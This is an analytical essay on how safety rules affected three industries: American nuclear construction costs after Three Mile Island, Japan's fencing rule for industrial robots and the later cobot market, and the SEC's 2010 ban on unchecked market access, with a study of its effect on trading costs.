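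The office also found large cost differences between plants built under the same federal rules. Long Island Lighting's Shoreham plant was expected to cost about $3,500 per kilowatt, more than four times as much as Duke Power's two McGuire reactors at $840. Costs fell by 8 to 10% for each site a company had previously built on. Plants in the Northeast cost 30 to 40% more than others, mainly because wages were higher and building seasons were shorter.

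*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed attempt to separate the causes. The researchers first looked at 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a design did not lower costs, and for three of the four standard designs studied, the first plant built was the cheapest.

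The study then divided the cost of one common type of plant into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the cost increase. Productivity on site also fell five to six times faster than in construction generally, with a steep drop between 1979 and 1980. The timing suggests that the accident greatly slowed the work.

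Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated how much safety rules contributed to rising costs by studying the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspections interrupting the work, roughly another 30% to research and design changes, and most of the rest to other causes of worsening performance on site, such as low morale and missing materials.

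The first 30% covers one building, whose direct costs made up only 3 to 4% of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987, though IFP presents it as a figure for whole plants between 1976 and 1988. It is also closer to a minimum than to a full estimate, because some of the design changes were for safety and some of the low morale may have come from constant inspection and rework.

### Coal plants in the same economy

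The industry had several problems besides regulation. American electricity demand grew by 7.1% a year between 1960 and 1972, but by only 2.6% a year between 1973 and 1982. Companies that had planned for the faster growth ended up with too many power stations. Their finances also deteriorated. Almost 80% had one of the top two credit ratings at the start of the 1970s, but fewer than a quarter did by the early 1980s. High interest rates especially hurt nuclear plants, because construction accounts for most of the cost of their electricity.

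In *Three Mile Island*, Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculated that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Companies cancelled or indefinitely deferred all 13 reactors they ordered after 1975. They had already stopped ordering reactors when the NRC wrote its new rules, so the rules did not cause orders to stop.

Coal plants are a useful comparison because they faced the same slow demand and the same financial markets. The Office of Technology Assessment reported these figures.

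| | Nuclear | Coal |
|---|---|---|
| Units cancelled, 1972–1983 | More than 100 | Fewer than half as many |
| Rise in real cost, from 1971 to plants due in the 1980s | More than fivefold | About threefold |
| Average construction time | From about 60 months to 120 | From 58 months to about 60 |
| New capacity planned for 1988–1991 | 11 gigawatts | 43 gigawatts |

Something specific to nuclear power was evidently making matters worse. Safety rules were part of it, but nuclear plants were also more complicated and more exposed to interest rates. The competitive argument is most convincing here. NRC rules applied equally to every nuclear operator, but a company that found nuclear power too expensive could build a coal plant instead, just as a shipper could send freight by truck.

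The switch caused deaths, because burning coal pollutes the air. In an unpublished draft, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power would have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths. They blame the accident for ending the growth in nuclear power that could have made this possible. That is far too many deaths to attribute to the accident or the rules that followed it, because so many reactor orders had already collapsed. But a safety rule can do uncounted harm if it pushes buyers towards a dirtier technology.

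### Plants that were already running

Owners of working reactors had different incentives, because they stood to lose heavily from an accident even if nobody outside the plant was hurt. A railroad in 1893 might pay $200 for a brakeman's death, but the owner of the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island lost the reactor and had to clean it up. Removing the fuel took from 1985 to 1990. The Office of Technology Assessment put the financial risk of an accident that disabled a plant at several billion dollars or more, and insurance covered only a fraction of it.

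After the accident, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the NRC describes as the industry's own "policing" group. Each company had good reason to want the others inspected, because one company's accident had just brought new rules for all of them. Most also sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers to one another.

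Safety and output largely rise together at a working reactor. When a fault shuts down a 1,000-megawatt plant for a day, its owner loses the sale of 24 million kilowatt-hours but still has to make loan payments. Better training and maintenance can prevent some of these faults, which might otherwise become dangerous.

The plants' performance improved. Eash-Gates and colleagues mention rising capacity factors, the share of their maximum possible output that reactors actually produce. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* cites the improved performance of the 104 operating plants as one reason for renewed interest in building more. Neither source measures how much of the improvement was due to INPO or the post-accident rules, and operators were also gaining experience. The NRC, judging its own work, says its changes reduced the risk to the public.

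The rules at least did not stop the existing industry from growing. Nuclear plants' share of American electricity peaked at about 23% in 1995, sixteen years after the accident, as companies finished reactors they had started earlier.

### France, South Korea and the US Navy

France built 58 reactors between 1970 and 2000, at lower cost than American ones and 2.6 years faster on average. The head of EDF, the French national utility, said that when an engineer suggested an improvement during construction, the company filed it for the next series of plants, but "right now, we change nothing". Costs rose whenever France introduced a new type of reactor, but later plants of the same type tended to be cheaper.

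Koomey and colleagues argue that the national audit Lovering and her co-authors used understated the cost of the French programme by leaving out €10 billion of construction-related costs. With interest included, they put the programme's total at €106 billion rather than €73 billion.

South Korea imported large foreign reactors instead of starting with small experimental ones, and a single utility designs, builds and operates its plants. Its reported costs fell continuously, though the exact trend is uncertain because the figures are unaudited. There is some supporting evidence from the United Arab Emirates, where a Korean company built four reactors at Barakah and the fourth cost half as much as the first.

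Strict safety standards alone cannot explain the difference between these countries and the United States. IFP notes that every country has adopted the principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which critics often blame for high American costs. The US Navy follows ALARA too, but stable requirements have made its reactors cheaper. The builders of the Virginia class of nuclear submarines settled the design requirements early and brought the cost down from about $2.8 billion for the first submarine to less than $2 billion, though nuclear ships still cost more than conventional ones.

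### Licensing reform

The United States had already tried to fix its licensing system in 1989, with a reform that let companies get permission to build and operate a plant in a single step, based on a complete design. IFP thinks the reform backfired. Because the NRC had approved every detail in advance, builders needed several more approvals for any change on site, and the new Westinghouse design they were using turned out to need many changes. In 2009, seven years after Westinghouse had applied for approval, the NRC also required the design to withstand an aircraft strike.

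Two projects used the system, one in Georgia and one in South Carolina. The South Carolina owners abandoned their project in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The cost of the Georgia reactors, at the Vogtle plant, rose from an initial estimate of $14 billion to at least $25 billion. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers at these sites placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's own cost guidelines assumed. After decades without new orders, few companies knew how to do the work.

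The latest reforms go further. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024, which reduced licensing fees. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite all its regulations within 18 months and to decide each application for a new reactor within 18 months, as described in POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). The order sets a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050.

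Some of the resulting rules deal only with delay. Legal hearings on contested applications often took years, and used to start only after NRC staff had finished their technical review. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026), they will now start as soon as practicable after the NRC accepts an objection, with limits of 6, 12 or 18 months depending on the case's complexity. The licensing standards stay the same. The new procedure applies to cases announced from 3 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

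Other changes affect how the NRC judges safety. In March 2026 it approved an optional new route to a licence, called Part 53, which relies more on calculating the probability of different accidents and less on detailed prescriptions. According to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, the rule no longer uses the term ALARA but still requires companies to control radioactive releases. In October the NRC also began letting companies reuse test data from government demonstration reactors. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared this could bypass independent civilian oversight, but the NRC said it would still do its own reviews (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, 2026).

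The NRC will have to meet its review deadline with fewer experienced people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior staff, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. A deadline speeds up reviews only if there are enough reviewers to meet it without skipping work.

The NRC has issued its first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, to TerraPower for a plant in Wyoming. It will be years before anyone knows whether the reforms lower costs. Faster hearings should shorten the wait before construction, but they won't speed up construction itself.

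### Engineering, changing rules and delay

The equipment required because of Three Mile Island was a fairly small part of the burden. According to IFP, the accident's safety changes added an estimated 10% to the labour cost of a new plant and 15% to the cost of its materials. For a company that included them in the design from the start, the expense would have been noticeable but hardly ruinous.

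Comparing similar plants built years apart indicates how much the rules introduced in between added to costs. The builders meant the plants in each pair to be identical except for regulatory changes and some improvements in management. St. Lucie 2 in Florida, finished in 1983, cost about 50% more in real terms than St. Lucie 1, finished in 1976. The Byron reactors in Illinois were expected to cost about 90% more than the same company's Zion reactors of a decade earlier. The new rules were therefore expensive even for experienced companies. But St. Lucie 2 was under construction when the accident happened and still took only six years to build, so a well-run project could be completed despite the disruption.

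Delay by itself raised costs modestly. In an example from the Office of Technology Assessment, with interest at 12% and general inflation at 7%, interest and rising component prices add 30% to the real cost of a plant that takes eight years to build and 48% to one that takes twelve. The four extra years therefore raise the plant's total real cost by about 14%.

Most of the remaining increase was in labour. A plant started in 1967 needed 3.5 hours of manual work per kilowatt, while plants due in the early 1980s needed 21.6, about six times as much. The quantities of most materials rose by only 25 to 50% between the early 1970s and 1980, according to an Oak Ridge estimate that IFP cites. Workers mostly spent longer on each tonne of steel and concrete. They spent some of that time redoing work to meet new rules and some waiting for tools or instructions.

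Stable rules would have avoided much of the rework, but not the cost of proving that every part was sound. From 1975, structural steel supports for nuclear plants cost two to three times as much as supports of the same quality for ordinary buildings, and quality-control procedures accounted for nearly all the difference.

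## Industrial robots behind fences

Since 1983, Japan has required factories to protect workers from moving robots, usually with a fence. Japanese robot makers still dominated the world market through the 1990s, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety controls cause a country to lose markets to rivals. But the rule became a handicap later, when engineers elsewhere began designing robots that could work beside people without a fence.

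### Two deaths

An industrial robot is usually a mechanical arm that repeats a stored sequence of movements. The arm sweeps through a large space, whereas the dangerous part of a saw stays in one place. It may also stop to wait for a signal from another machine, so a worker can easily think it is switched off. Early robots could not sense a person nearby, and electrical interference could set them moving unexpectedly. *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982), a note from a government research institute, reported that Japan then had more than 90,000 robots and that their poor reliability was already causing accidents.

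Robert Williams, 25, worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where a one-ton robot fetched parts from storage. On 25 January 1979 the robot was running slowly, and Williams reportedly climbed into the storage rack to get the parts himself, according to Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot*. The robot's arm hit him in the head and killed him. His family sued the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, claiming that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* reports that a jury took two and a half hours to award them $10 million. The prospect of such awards gave robot makers a strong financial reason to prevent accidents, at least in the United States.

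Kenji Urada died in July 1981 at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Japan. He had reportedly climbed over a safety fence to work on equipment around a faulty robot. The robot's arm pressed against his back and ruptured his internal organs, according to *産業用ロボットの特別規制について*, Fujimori's (藤森) study of Japan's special rules for robots.

Both men were dealing with a faulty machine. Fujimori describes this as a common pattern, in which a robot develops a fault, a worker steps in to fix it and the robot suddenly restarts. Three decades later, Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) found that entering a robot's working area for maintenance and inspection was still the most common cause of robot accidents in Japan. Keeping production workers away from a robot is therefore not enough, because somebody has to go in and repair it.

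### How the controls work

The standard protection is a fence with an interlock on its gate. An interlock is a device that prevents a dangerous action until a stated condition is met. Here the condition is a closed gate, so opening the gate stops the robot. Closing it should not be enough to restart the robot, because somebody may still be inside. A worker has to restart it from outside the fence. Emergency-stop buttons let anyone nearby stop the robot at once. Interlocks and emergency stops are authority controls because they work whatever the robot's program tells the arm to do.

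An interlocked gate protects only people who use the gate. In July 1984 a robot in an American die-casting plant killed an operator who had got past a safety rail. The gate in the rail had an interlock, but the *Fatal Accident Summary Report* from the CDC, the American public health agency, describes a 32-inch gap beside the gate and a 19-inch gap at the far end of the rail. The operator had been trained and warned about going inside, and colleagues had seen him do it before. After the death, the employer replaced the rail with a chain-link fence, according to the CDC.

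Fences can't protect an operator who has to stand beside the robot to teach it movements. The robot therefore moves slowly during teaching, and the operator holds a three-position switch. The robot can move only while the operator presses the switch lightly into its middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the robot, because a frightened person might do either.

*Global harmonization of safety regulations for the use of industrial robots* (Saito, Hoshi and colleagues, 2015) describes a demonstration robot that uses the same kind of switch to check that a stopped arm stays still. If the arm moves by as little as 0.4 millimetres, it pushes the switch out of its middle position, which cuts the power. The brakes also clamp if they lose their electric current.

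Newer robots can share a space with people. Some measure the distance to the nearest person, slow down as it shrinks and stop before contact. Others have so little force that they should not injure anyone they touch. These functions depend on sensors and software that can fail, so ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, sets requirements for the control system. According to Japan's labour ministry (MHLW), no single fault may disable a safety function, and the system must detect any reasonably foreseeable fault. A companion document, ISO/TS 15066, limits the force and pressure a robot may apply when it touches a person. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 added those limits to the main standard. The American standard, R15.06, is voluntary and closely follows the international one.

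### Japan's rule of 1983

Before Urada's death, Japan had no rules specifically for robots. In 1982 the labour ministry surveyed 190 cases of robot use and found that six accidents had happened in 1981, five of them involving contact with the arm. It amended its safety ordinance in 1983 to require employers to install a fence or enclosure, or take other preventive steps, where contact with a robot could endanger a worker. Employers also had to train people who taught or inspected robots and write procedures for that work.

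The rule allowed alternatives to fences, despite its reputation for rigidity. According to Fujimori, the ministry also accepted light beams, ultrasonic sensors or pressure mats that stopped the robot. An employer could also post a guard, or put up a rope or chain with a warning sign as long as everyone knew to keep out.

It also exempted robots whose motors were each rated at 80 watts or less, a limit that inspectors could easily check. The labour ministry treated this as roughly equivalent to a force of 150 newtons, about the weight of a 15-kilogram load. But power is force multiplied by speed, so the equivalence holds only when the arm moves at about half a metre a second. The same motor, geared down to a tenth of a metre a second, could push with up to 800 newtons, so the limit was a crude measure of danger.

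Robot makers needed no government approval before selling a new model. Japan required permits to manufacture boilers and cranes but did not extend that system to robots. The factories that used robots bore the cost of the 1983 rule, mostly in fencing, training and floor space, and the rule did not apply to robots sold abroad.

Accidents fell as the rules and standards spread, according to *機能安全活用実践マニュアル ロボットシステム編* (2018), a manual that Japan's industrial safety association (JISHA) wrote for the ministry. But robots were still causing about 30 accidents a year, more than half of which involved people being trapped or struck. The manual does not separate the effect of the law from that of better robots. The 1982 survey cannot serve as a baseline because it covered only 190 cases.

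### Japan's lead in robots

The rule was introduced during a boom in robot production, and the boom continued. Japan's annual production grew from ¥78.4 billion in 1980 to ¥544 billion in 1990, according to Hondai's (本台) *日本のロボット産業の現状と課題* (2007). Production then levelled off, but exports took a growing share and overtook domestic sales in 2003. In the 1990s Japanese companies supplied about 90% of the robots sold worldwide. Their share was still a little under 60% in 2017, or 210,000 of about 380,000 robots, according to *ロボットを取り巻く環境変化と今後の施策の方向性* (2019) by Japan's industry ministry, METI.

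Installations are a better measure of whether the rule deterred Japanese factories from using robots. The figures below are in thousands of new robots a year and come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). JARA, the Japanese robot makers' association, reported the IFR figures for 2009 and 2011, and Mizuho Bank's *日本産業の中期見通し（ロボット）* reported those for the later years. The world totals for 2009 and 2011 are sums of rounded figures.

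| Year | Japan | China | Europe | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 13 | 6 | 21 | 62 |
| 2011 | 28 | 23 | 44 | 168 |
| 2013 | 25 | 37 | 43 | 178 |
| 2015 | 35 | 69 | 50 | 254 |
| 2017 | 46 | 138 | 66 | 381 |

In 2011 Japan installed more robots than any other country, narrowly ahead of South Korea with 26,000, China with 23,000 and the United States with 21,000. China installed only about 1,000 in 2001. It overtook Japan in 2013, although Japan still had the most robots in use in April 2015, according to METI's *ロボットに関する規制・制度改革について* (2015). By 2017 Japan no longer had the most robots relative to its workforce, with 308 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with 710 in South Korea, 322 in Germany and 200 in the United States.

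Japan's lead had other causes. Its car and electronics companies adopted robots early, and Mizuho Bank argues that robot makers became competitive by serving this home market. The robot makers had been gaining experience since the 1960s. Production might have grown even faster without the rule, but a fence barely limited what an early robot could do. A welding robot in a car factory worked best with nobody near it, and a large plant usually had room for the enclosure.

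The first edition of ISO 10218, published in the early 1990s, drew on a Japanese industrial standard based on Japan's 1983 rule, according to Saito and colleagues. Foreign factories that followed the international standard had to take similar precautions. The rule is therefore unlikely to explain the fall in Japanese robot makers' market share, especially since it did not apply to their exports.

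### Robots without fences

A 2006 revision of the international standard, ISO 10218, allowed people and robots to work in the same space under certain conditions, including an 80-watt limit. The next revision, in 2011, dropped that figure and required an assessment of each installation's risks instead, but Japan kept its own limit.

By then a Danish company, Universal Robots, was selling collaborative robots, or "cobots", which are usually light, fairly cheap and easy to program. It introduced them to industry in late 2008, working closely with Volkswagen and other German carmakers. By 2018 it claimed 58% of the world cobot market by value, according to its own survey, which Mizuho Bank cites. Fanuc and Yaskawa of Japan, two of the world's largest robot makers, were trying to catch up.

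Kawasaki Heavy Industries, the company where Urada had died, asked the government to change the rule in April 2013. Its *産業用ロボット規制改革の要望* used the final assembly of cars as an example. A line making 200,000 cars a year might employ 500 people on each shift and fit 1,000 to 2,000 parts, many of them heavy, soft or awkwardly shaped. Kawasaki wanted a robot to carry each part to the car and a worker to guide it into place, which a fence between them would make impossible. The company said the rule restricted the use of robots in Japan and encouraged their use overseas.

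Kawasaki sold robots, so it had an interest in a looser rule. Japanese manufacturers had also been moving production abroad for decades, and Kawasaki mentioned cheaper labour and land as attractions. Its argument about small factories is more convincing, because they often have no space for a fenced robot, however much they could save by using one. In a customer story from Kawasaki Robotics, the owner of a small factory says he could install a robot only because it did not need a fence. The story is advertising, but lack of space is a plausible obstacle.

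The government had other evidence of demand. In 2011, at the labour ministry's request, a state research institute surveyed 36 robot makers and 14 users, of whom 42% wanted collaborative operation. Saito and colleagues point out that the survey also gave reasons for caution. Some 44% of the makers and 36% of the users did not collect accident data, which would make it hard for them to assess the risks of removing a fence.

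### After the 2013 reform

On 24 December 2013 the labour ministry changed its interpretation of the rule but not the text of the ordinance. The ministry's *産業用ロボットと人との協働作業が可能となる安全基準を明確化しました* (2013) sets out two cases in which a factory could now run a more powerful robot without a fence. The employer could either assess the risks, take precautions and record its conclusion that no danger to workers remained, or use a robot designed, built and installed to ISO 10218, with technical documents to prove it. A factory that met neither condition still had to keep people and robots apart.

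The ministry called this a clarification, because it had been unclear whether people could legally work alongside robots. Kawasaki had told the government that the law did not allow it, but three months later Kawasaki Robotics' *e-News* (2013) told customers only that it was "uncertain". Doubt about the law may therefore have caused some of the lost business, and the ministry could have resolved that doubt years earlier with little effort.

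Japanese companies were slow to enter the cobot market after the change. Kawasaki entered in 2015, and as of April 2018 Mitsubishi Electric was planning to launch its first model in 2019. The international limits on contact force were still in draft at the time of the reform, which may have made companies hesitate. Analysts blamed both the old regulations and the companies' own judgement, according to Daily Sabah's *Collaborative robots or cobots work alongside humans* (2018). Fanuc director Kazuo Hariki admitted, "We didn't expect large manufacturers would want to use such robots."

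Hariki's admission weakens the case against the rule but does not refute it. Nothing stopped Fanuc from selling cobots in Germany, and Universal Robots faced the same restrictions as Fanuc when it began selling in Japan in 2012. But robot makers learn from nearby customers, so Fanuc might have noticed the demand sooner if Japanese factories had been free to try cobots in 2008. An early home market probably helped Japanese companies lead in conventional robots, and the lack of one for cobots may well be part of the reason they fell behind.

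Mizuho Bank attributes some of the growth in Japanese robot demand after 2014 to the reform and some to tax breaks, at a time of labour shortages. The IFR's installation figures cannot separate these causes, and comparing Japan with the rest of the world excluding China gives different results depending on the starting year. From 2013 to 2017, installations rose by 81% in Japan and by 70% elsewhere, which suggests that the reform helped. But 2013 was a poor year for Japan, and from 2012 to 2017 installations rose by only 59% there and by 84% elsewhere. The figures also cover all industrial robots, so a large rise in cobots could be hard to see.

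The market that Japanese companies missed was still small. Some forecasters in 2018 expected it to grow to more than $10 billion over the next decade, several dozen times its size at the time. That implies annual sales in 2018 of a few hundred million dollars, in an industry worth $40 billion. The rule may have deprived Japan of an early lead in a promising product, but the country's robot industry survived.

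An expert told a Japanese government panel in July 2019 that Japan had sometimes been too strict about safety and sometimes ignored it, and that other countries had got ahead before new companies could enter the market (METI, *第６回 ロボットによる社会変革推進会議 議事要旨*, 2019). But the expert also said that conventional industrial robots had clear safety principles and had spread around the world, and that cobots needed equally clear principles before companies would feel able to invest.

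### Robots and injury rates

A rule that keeps robots out of a factory can also leave people doing dangerous work by hand. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) measured how robots affected injuries in the United States between 2005 and 2011. It compared local labour markets with different exposure to robots, using annual injury records from about 80,000 workplaces. An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 1.8. In manufacturing, the reduction was 1.75.

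The injury rates were per hour worked, so they did not fall simply because robots had replaced people. The sample covered larger workplaces in high-hazard industries, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. But the same rise in robots increased deaths from drug or alcohol abuse by 10.5%. Gihleb and colleagues suggest that workers' fears and the pressure on their jobs may be responsible. They found no significant effect on mental health in Germany, where robots had not caused disruptive job losses.

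Most later studies also link robots with fewer injuries. VoxChina's *Robots as Guardians* reports that robots are associated with safer workplaces in China on three separate measures, one of them based on internet searches about injury compensation. Amazon is an apparent exception. Brookings' *Keeping workers safe in the automation revolution* cites an analysis of federal safety data that found especially high injury rates at Amazon facilities with robots. This could be due to the way people work alongside the robots, or to differences between the warehouses where Amazon installs them and those where it doesn't.

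None of this research tests fences directly. The closest study, *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths* (De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic, 2025), found that in European manufacturing between 2011 and 2019, a 10% increase in robots reduced injuries by 1.96% but deaths by only 0.066%. The benefits appeared only in high-tech industries and in countries where industrial relations gave workers strong protection. Those countries differ in many other ways, so the finding does not prove that protection makes robots safer, but it suggests that installing robots faster, with weaker protection for workers, would not necessarily reduce injuries.

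## Stock trading by computer: the 2010 ban on unchecked orders

In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, banned naked access, in which traders' computers sent orders to an exchange without any check by a broker. The checks delayed orders, and some traders made their living by being a fraction of a millisecond faster than everyone else. The last part of the rule took effect for the whole share market on a single day, so researchers could measure its effects more directly than is possible for railways, reactors or robots. They found that trading became slightly cheaper for investors and that some of the fastest traders left the market.

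The rule did not stop Knight Capital, one of the country's largest brokers, from losing more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Knight had never built the controls that the rule required.

### Orders without a check

Only registered brokers can be members of an American stock exchange, so everyone else has to trade through a broker. Orders traditionally passed through the broker's computers, but under a newer arrangement called sponsored access, a client sent orders straight to the exchange using the broker's identifying code. This access was called "naked" if nobody checked the orders before they arrived. The SEC (2010) pointed out that the broker was legally responsible for every trade made under its code, yet it might not know what the client was doing and had no way to stop it. Some brokers took the client's word that it had its own controls.

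Traders sent unchecked orders because they were faster. A market maker is a trader who offers to buy a share at one price, say $20.00, and to sell it at a slightly higher one, say $20.01, and earns the difference. If news suddenly makes the share worth $20.05, the first computer to reach the exchange can buy at $20.01 before the market maker withdraws the offer. The second computer gets nothing, so even a tiny lead is worth paying for. The research firm Aite estimated that a typical connection through a broker's systems took 4 to 8 milliseconds, according to WatersTechnology's *Aite: Naked Access Ready for Reform*. Some computers were accepting new offers within a fifth of a millisecond.

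Naked access was common. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, which set out the rule, cites an Aite estimate that such access accounted for 38% of American share trading. One brokerage thought the figure could be anywhere from 10% to 38%.

Brokers had a competitive reason to let clients send unchecked orders to exchanges. A broker that checked orders made its clients slower than its rivals' clients, and those who depended on speed would presumably have left. Exchanges may have faced the same problem. In January 2010 the SEC approved a Nasdaq rule that would have made brokers control this kind of access, but Nasdaq put off applying it for almost a year. It may have feared losing orders to other exchanges, or it may just have been waiting for the SEC, which had also proposed its own rule that January.

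### A thousand orders a second

Mistaken orders had already caused alarming incidents. In September 2008, erroneous orders from a single participant briefly cut the price of Google shares by as much as 93%. A year later, the firm Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million because a smaller broker trading through it had far exceeded its credit limit.

The SEC gave an example of how much worse such an error could be. If a faulty program sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million in total. A person watching a screen could easily take two minutes to realise that something was wrong and find the cause.

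The SEC proposed the rule more than three months before the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American markets fell by more than 5% within minutes and soon recovered. The SEC cited the crash as evidence of how fast trouble could spread from one share to the rest of the market, but the crash had not prompted the rule. This makes the case unusual, since Congress ordered positive train control less than five weeks after a fatal collision.

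Exchanges also had circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share after its price has moved too far. Order-entry errors triggered them twice in 2010, for the Washington Post Company in June and for Progress Energy in September. A market-wide halt stops trading in all shares. Halts limit the damage from an error whatever its source, but they act only after prices have moved, and they stop everybody from trading. A check at the broker stops only the faulty orders, before they reach the market.

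### What Rule 15c3-5 required

The SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) required brokers to put automatic checks between the trader and the exchange. The checks are an authority control because the program that chooses the trades does not control whether its orders pass.

A broker first has to set a credit limit for each client and a capital limit for its own trading, and its system must reject any order that would exceed either limit. Orders count towards the limit when the trader sends them, even if nobody has accepted them, because waiting until the trades have gone through may be too late. If the client in the SEC's example had a limit of $1 million, the broker's system would let through 166 orders and reject the 167th, after about a sixth of a second.

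A limit is harder to enforce when a client trades on several exchanges, because somebody has to keep a running total. The SEC allowed brokers to divide the limit among the exchanges instead. A client with a $1 million limit and five exchanges could have $200,000 on each, but the broker could not move any unused amount from one exchange to another.

The system must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is implausible or they seem to be duplicates. In one of the SEC's examples, a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 types an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Other checks block people who are not authorized to trade and orders for shares that a client is not allowed to buy or sell.

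The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks. A hedge fund cannot run them on itself, although a client that is also a registered broker may take over some of them if it is better placed to do so. Themis Trading's *More Academic Evidence That High Quote Rates Hurt Market Quality* (2013) quotes Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, comparing naked access to "giving your car keys to a friend who doesn't have a license". She said the new rule would require the broker to stay in the car and keep control of it.

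The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

### The objections

Nearly all of the 47 letters that the SEC received supported the rule's aim, but several disputed its scope. One called the rule duplicative, unnecessary and costly. Smith (2010), in *Sponsored Access Regulation and Market Fairness*, warned that Washington might be regulating too broadly. The SEC replied that a prudent broker already had most of these controls and so would pay little extra. That reply was reasonable, but it left each broker to judge whether its existing controls were good enough.

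Other critics wanted the exchanges to run the checks, which would have treated all orders alike. The SEC still made brokers responsible for them, though it let brokers use an exchange's tools as part of their own system. It did make some practical concessions. Certain high-speed strategies cancel most of their orders, so counting each order in full would greatly overstate their risk. Commenters feared this would drive useful trading out of the market. The SEC let brokers count such orders at a discount if they had a sound model of how many would go through.

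The most serious objection was about delay. Adam Afshar, who ran an automated trading firm, predicted a two-tier market "in which the broker-dealers trade fast and customers trade slower" (Flanagan, 2011, *Market Access Rule Debated*). His concern was reasonable. Brokers had to check their own orders too, but they could do so inside their own systems, while a client had to go through someone else's. A large trading firm could avoid this by becoming a broker itself, but a small one might not be able to afford to.

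Brokers also needed time to develop and test the credit and capital limits, so the SEC (2011) postponed those limits from 14 July 2011 to 30 November. The other checks on share orders took effect in July as planned. The postponement let researchers separate the effect of the credit and capital limits from that of the rest of the rule.

### Measuring the effect

Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, studied the November deadline. They chose 120 American shares, 40 each from large, medium and small companies, and followed them from October 2011 to January 2012, which gave 9,600 daily observations. In simplified form, they estimated this equation for each outcome, such as the cost of trading:

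outcome = the share's own average + a time trend + β × (1 after 30 November, 0 before) + adjustments

The key number is β, the change after the deadline that the other terms do not explain. The adjustments account for the share's price, price movement during the day and trading volume.

The effective spread measures what a trader pays to trade. It is the gap between the price of a trade and the midpoint of the best offers to buy and sell. Price impact measures how far that midpoint moves against the market maker in the few seconds after the trade. It is high when market makers repeatedly sell just before prices rise, as happens when faster traders accept their out-of-date offers. Market makers recover these losses by charging everyone a wider spread.

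The changes below come from the study's *Internet Appendix to “Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity”*. The percentages for quotes and trades are converted from logarithms in the original.

| Change after 30 November 2011 | All shares | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trades made 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds after a new quote (percentage points) | −2.1 | −0.7 | −3.1 | −2.9 |
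| Number of quotes | −24% | −24% | −24% | −25% |
| Number of trades | −15% | −17% | −17% | −12% |
| Price impact after five seconds (percentage points) | −0.005 | −0.003 | −0.005 | −0.007 |
| Effective spread (percentage points) | −0.004 | −0.002 | −0.004 | −0.005 |

The first row shows that fewer trades happened within a fifth of a millisecond of a new quote, and more took at least nine-tenths of a millisecond. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the checks slowed orders and forced some strategies that depended on speed out of the market.

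Market makers reacted sooner after the ban, changing or withdrawing slightly more of their Nasdaq quotes within three milliseconds of a trade on another exchange. The rule slowed everyone's orders, but it probably helped market makers because some of those who used to trade against their outdated quotes had left. Withdrawing a quote also adds nothing to a trader's exposure, so it presumably did not need a credit check.

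The effective spread averaged about 0.067% over the period, so a fall of 0.004 percentage points is a reduction of about 6%, or 40 cents on a $10,000 trade. That is negligible for an individual investor, but it adds up to $40,000 for every billion dollars traded. The realised spread, which is what market makers keep after price impact, hardly changed, so competition led them to pass the benefit on to the people trading with them.

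An earlier working paper had larger figures, though the published ones are more reliable. According to Themis Trading, a brokerage that has long criticised high-speed trading, the working paper found that effective spreads fell by 9.6% and quoted spreads by 12.5%, while the number of shares on offer at the best prices rose by 41%.

### How far to trust the result

The rule applied to every American share on the same day, so the researchers could not compare shares with and without the checks. Something else might have made trading cheaper that winter. Prices became less volatile over the period, which reduces market makers' risk and usually narrows spreads by itself. The researchers allowed for each share's volatility, and the results barely changed when they used a general index of market volatility instead.

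They also ran the same test around 30 November 2012, when no rule took effect, to see whether trading costs always fall at the end of the year. Price impact did not change significantly. When they combined the two years, the fall specific to 2011 was still clear, though over the first second after a trade it was about half as large as in the main result.

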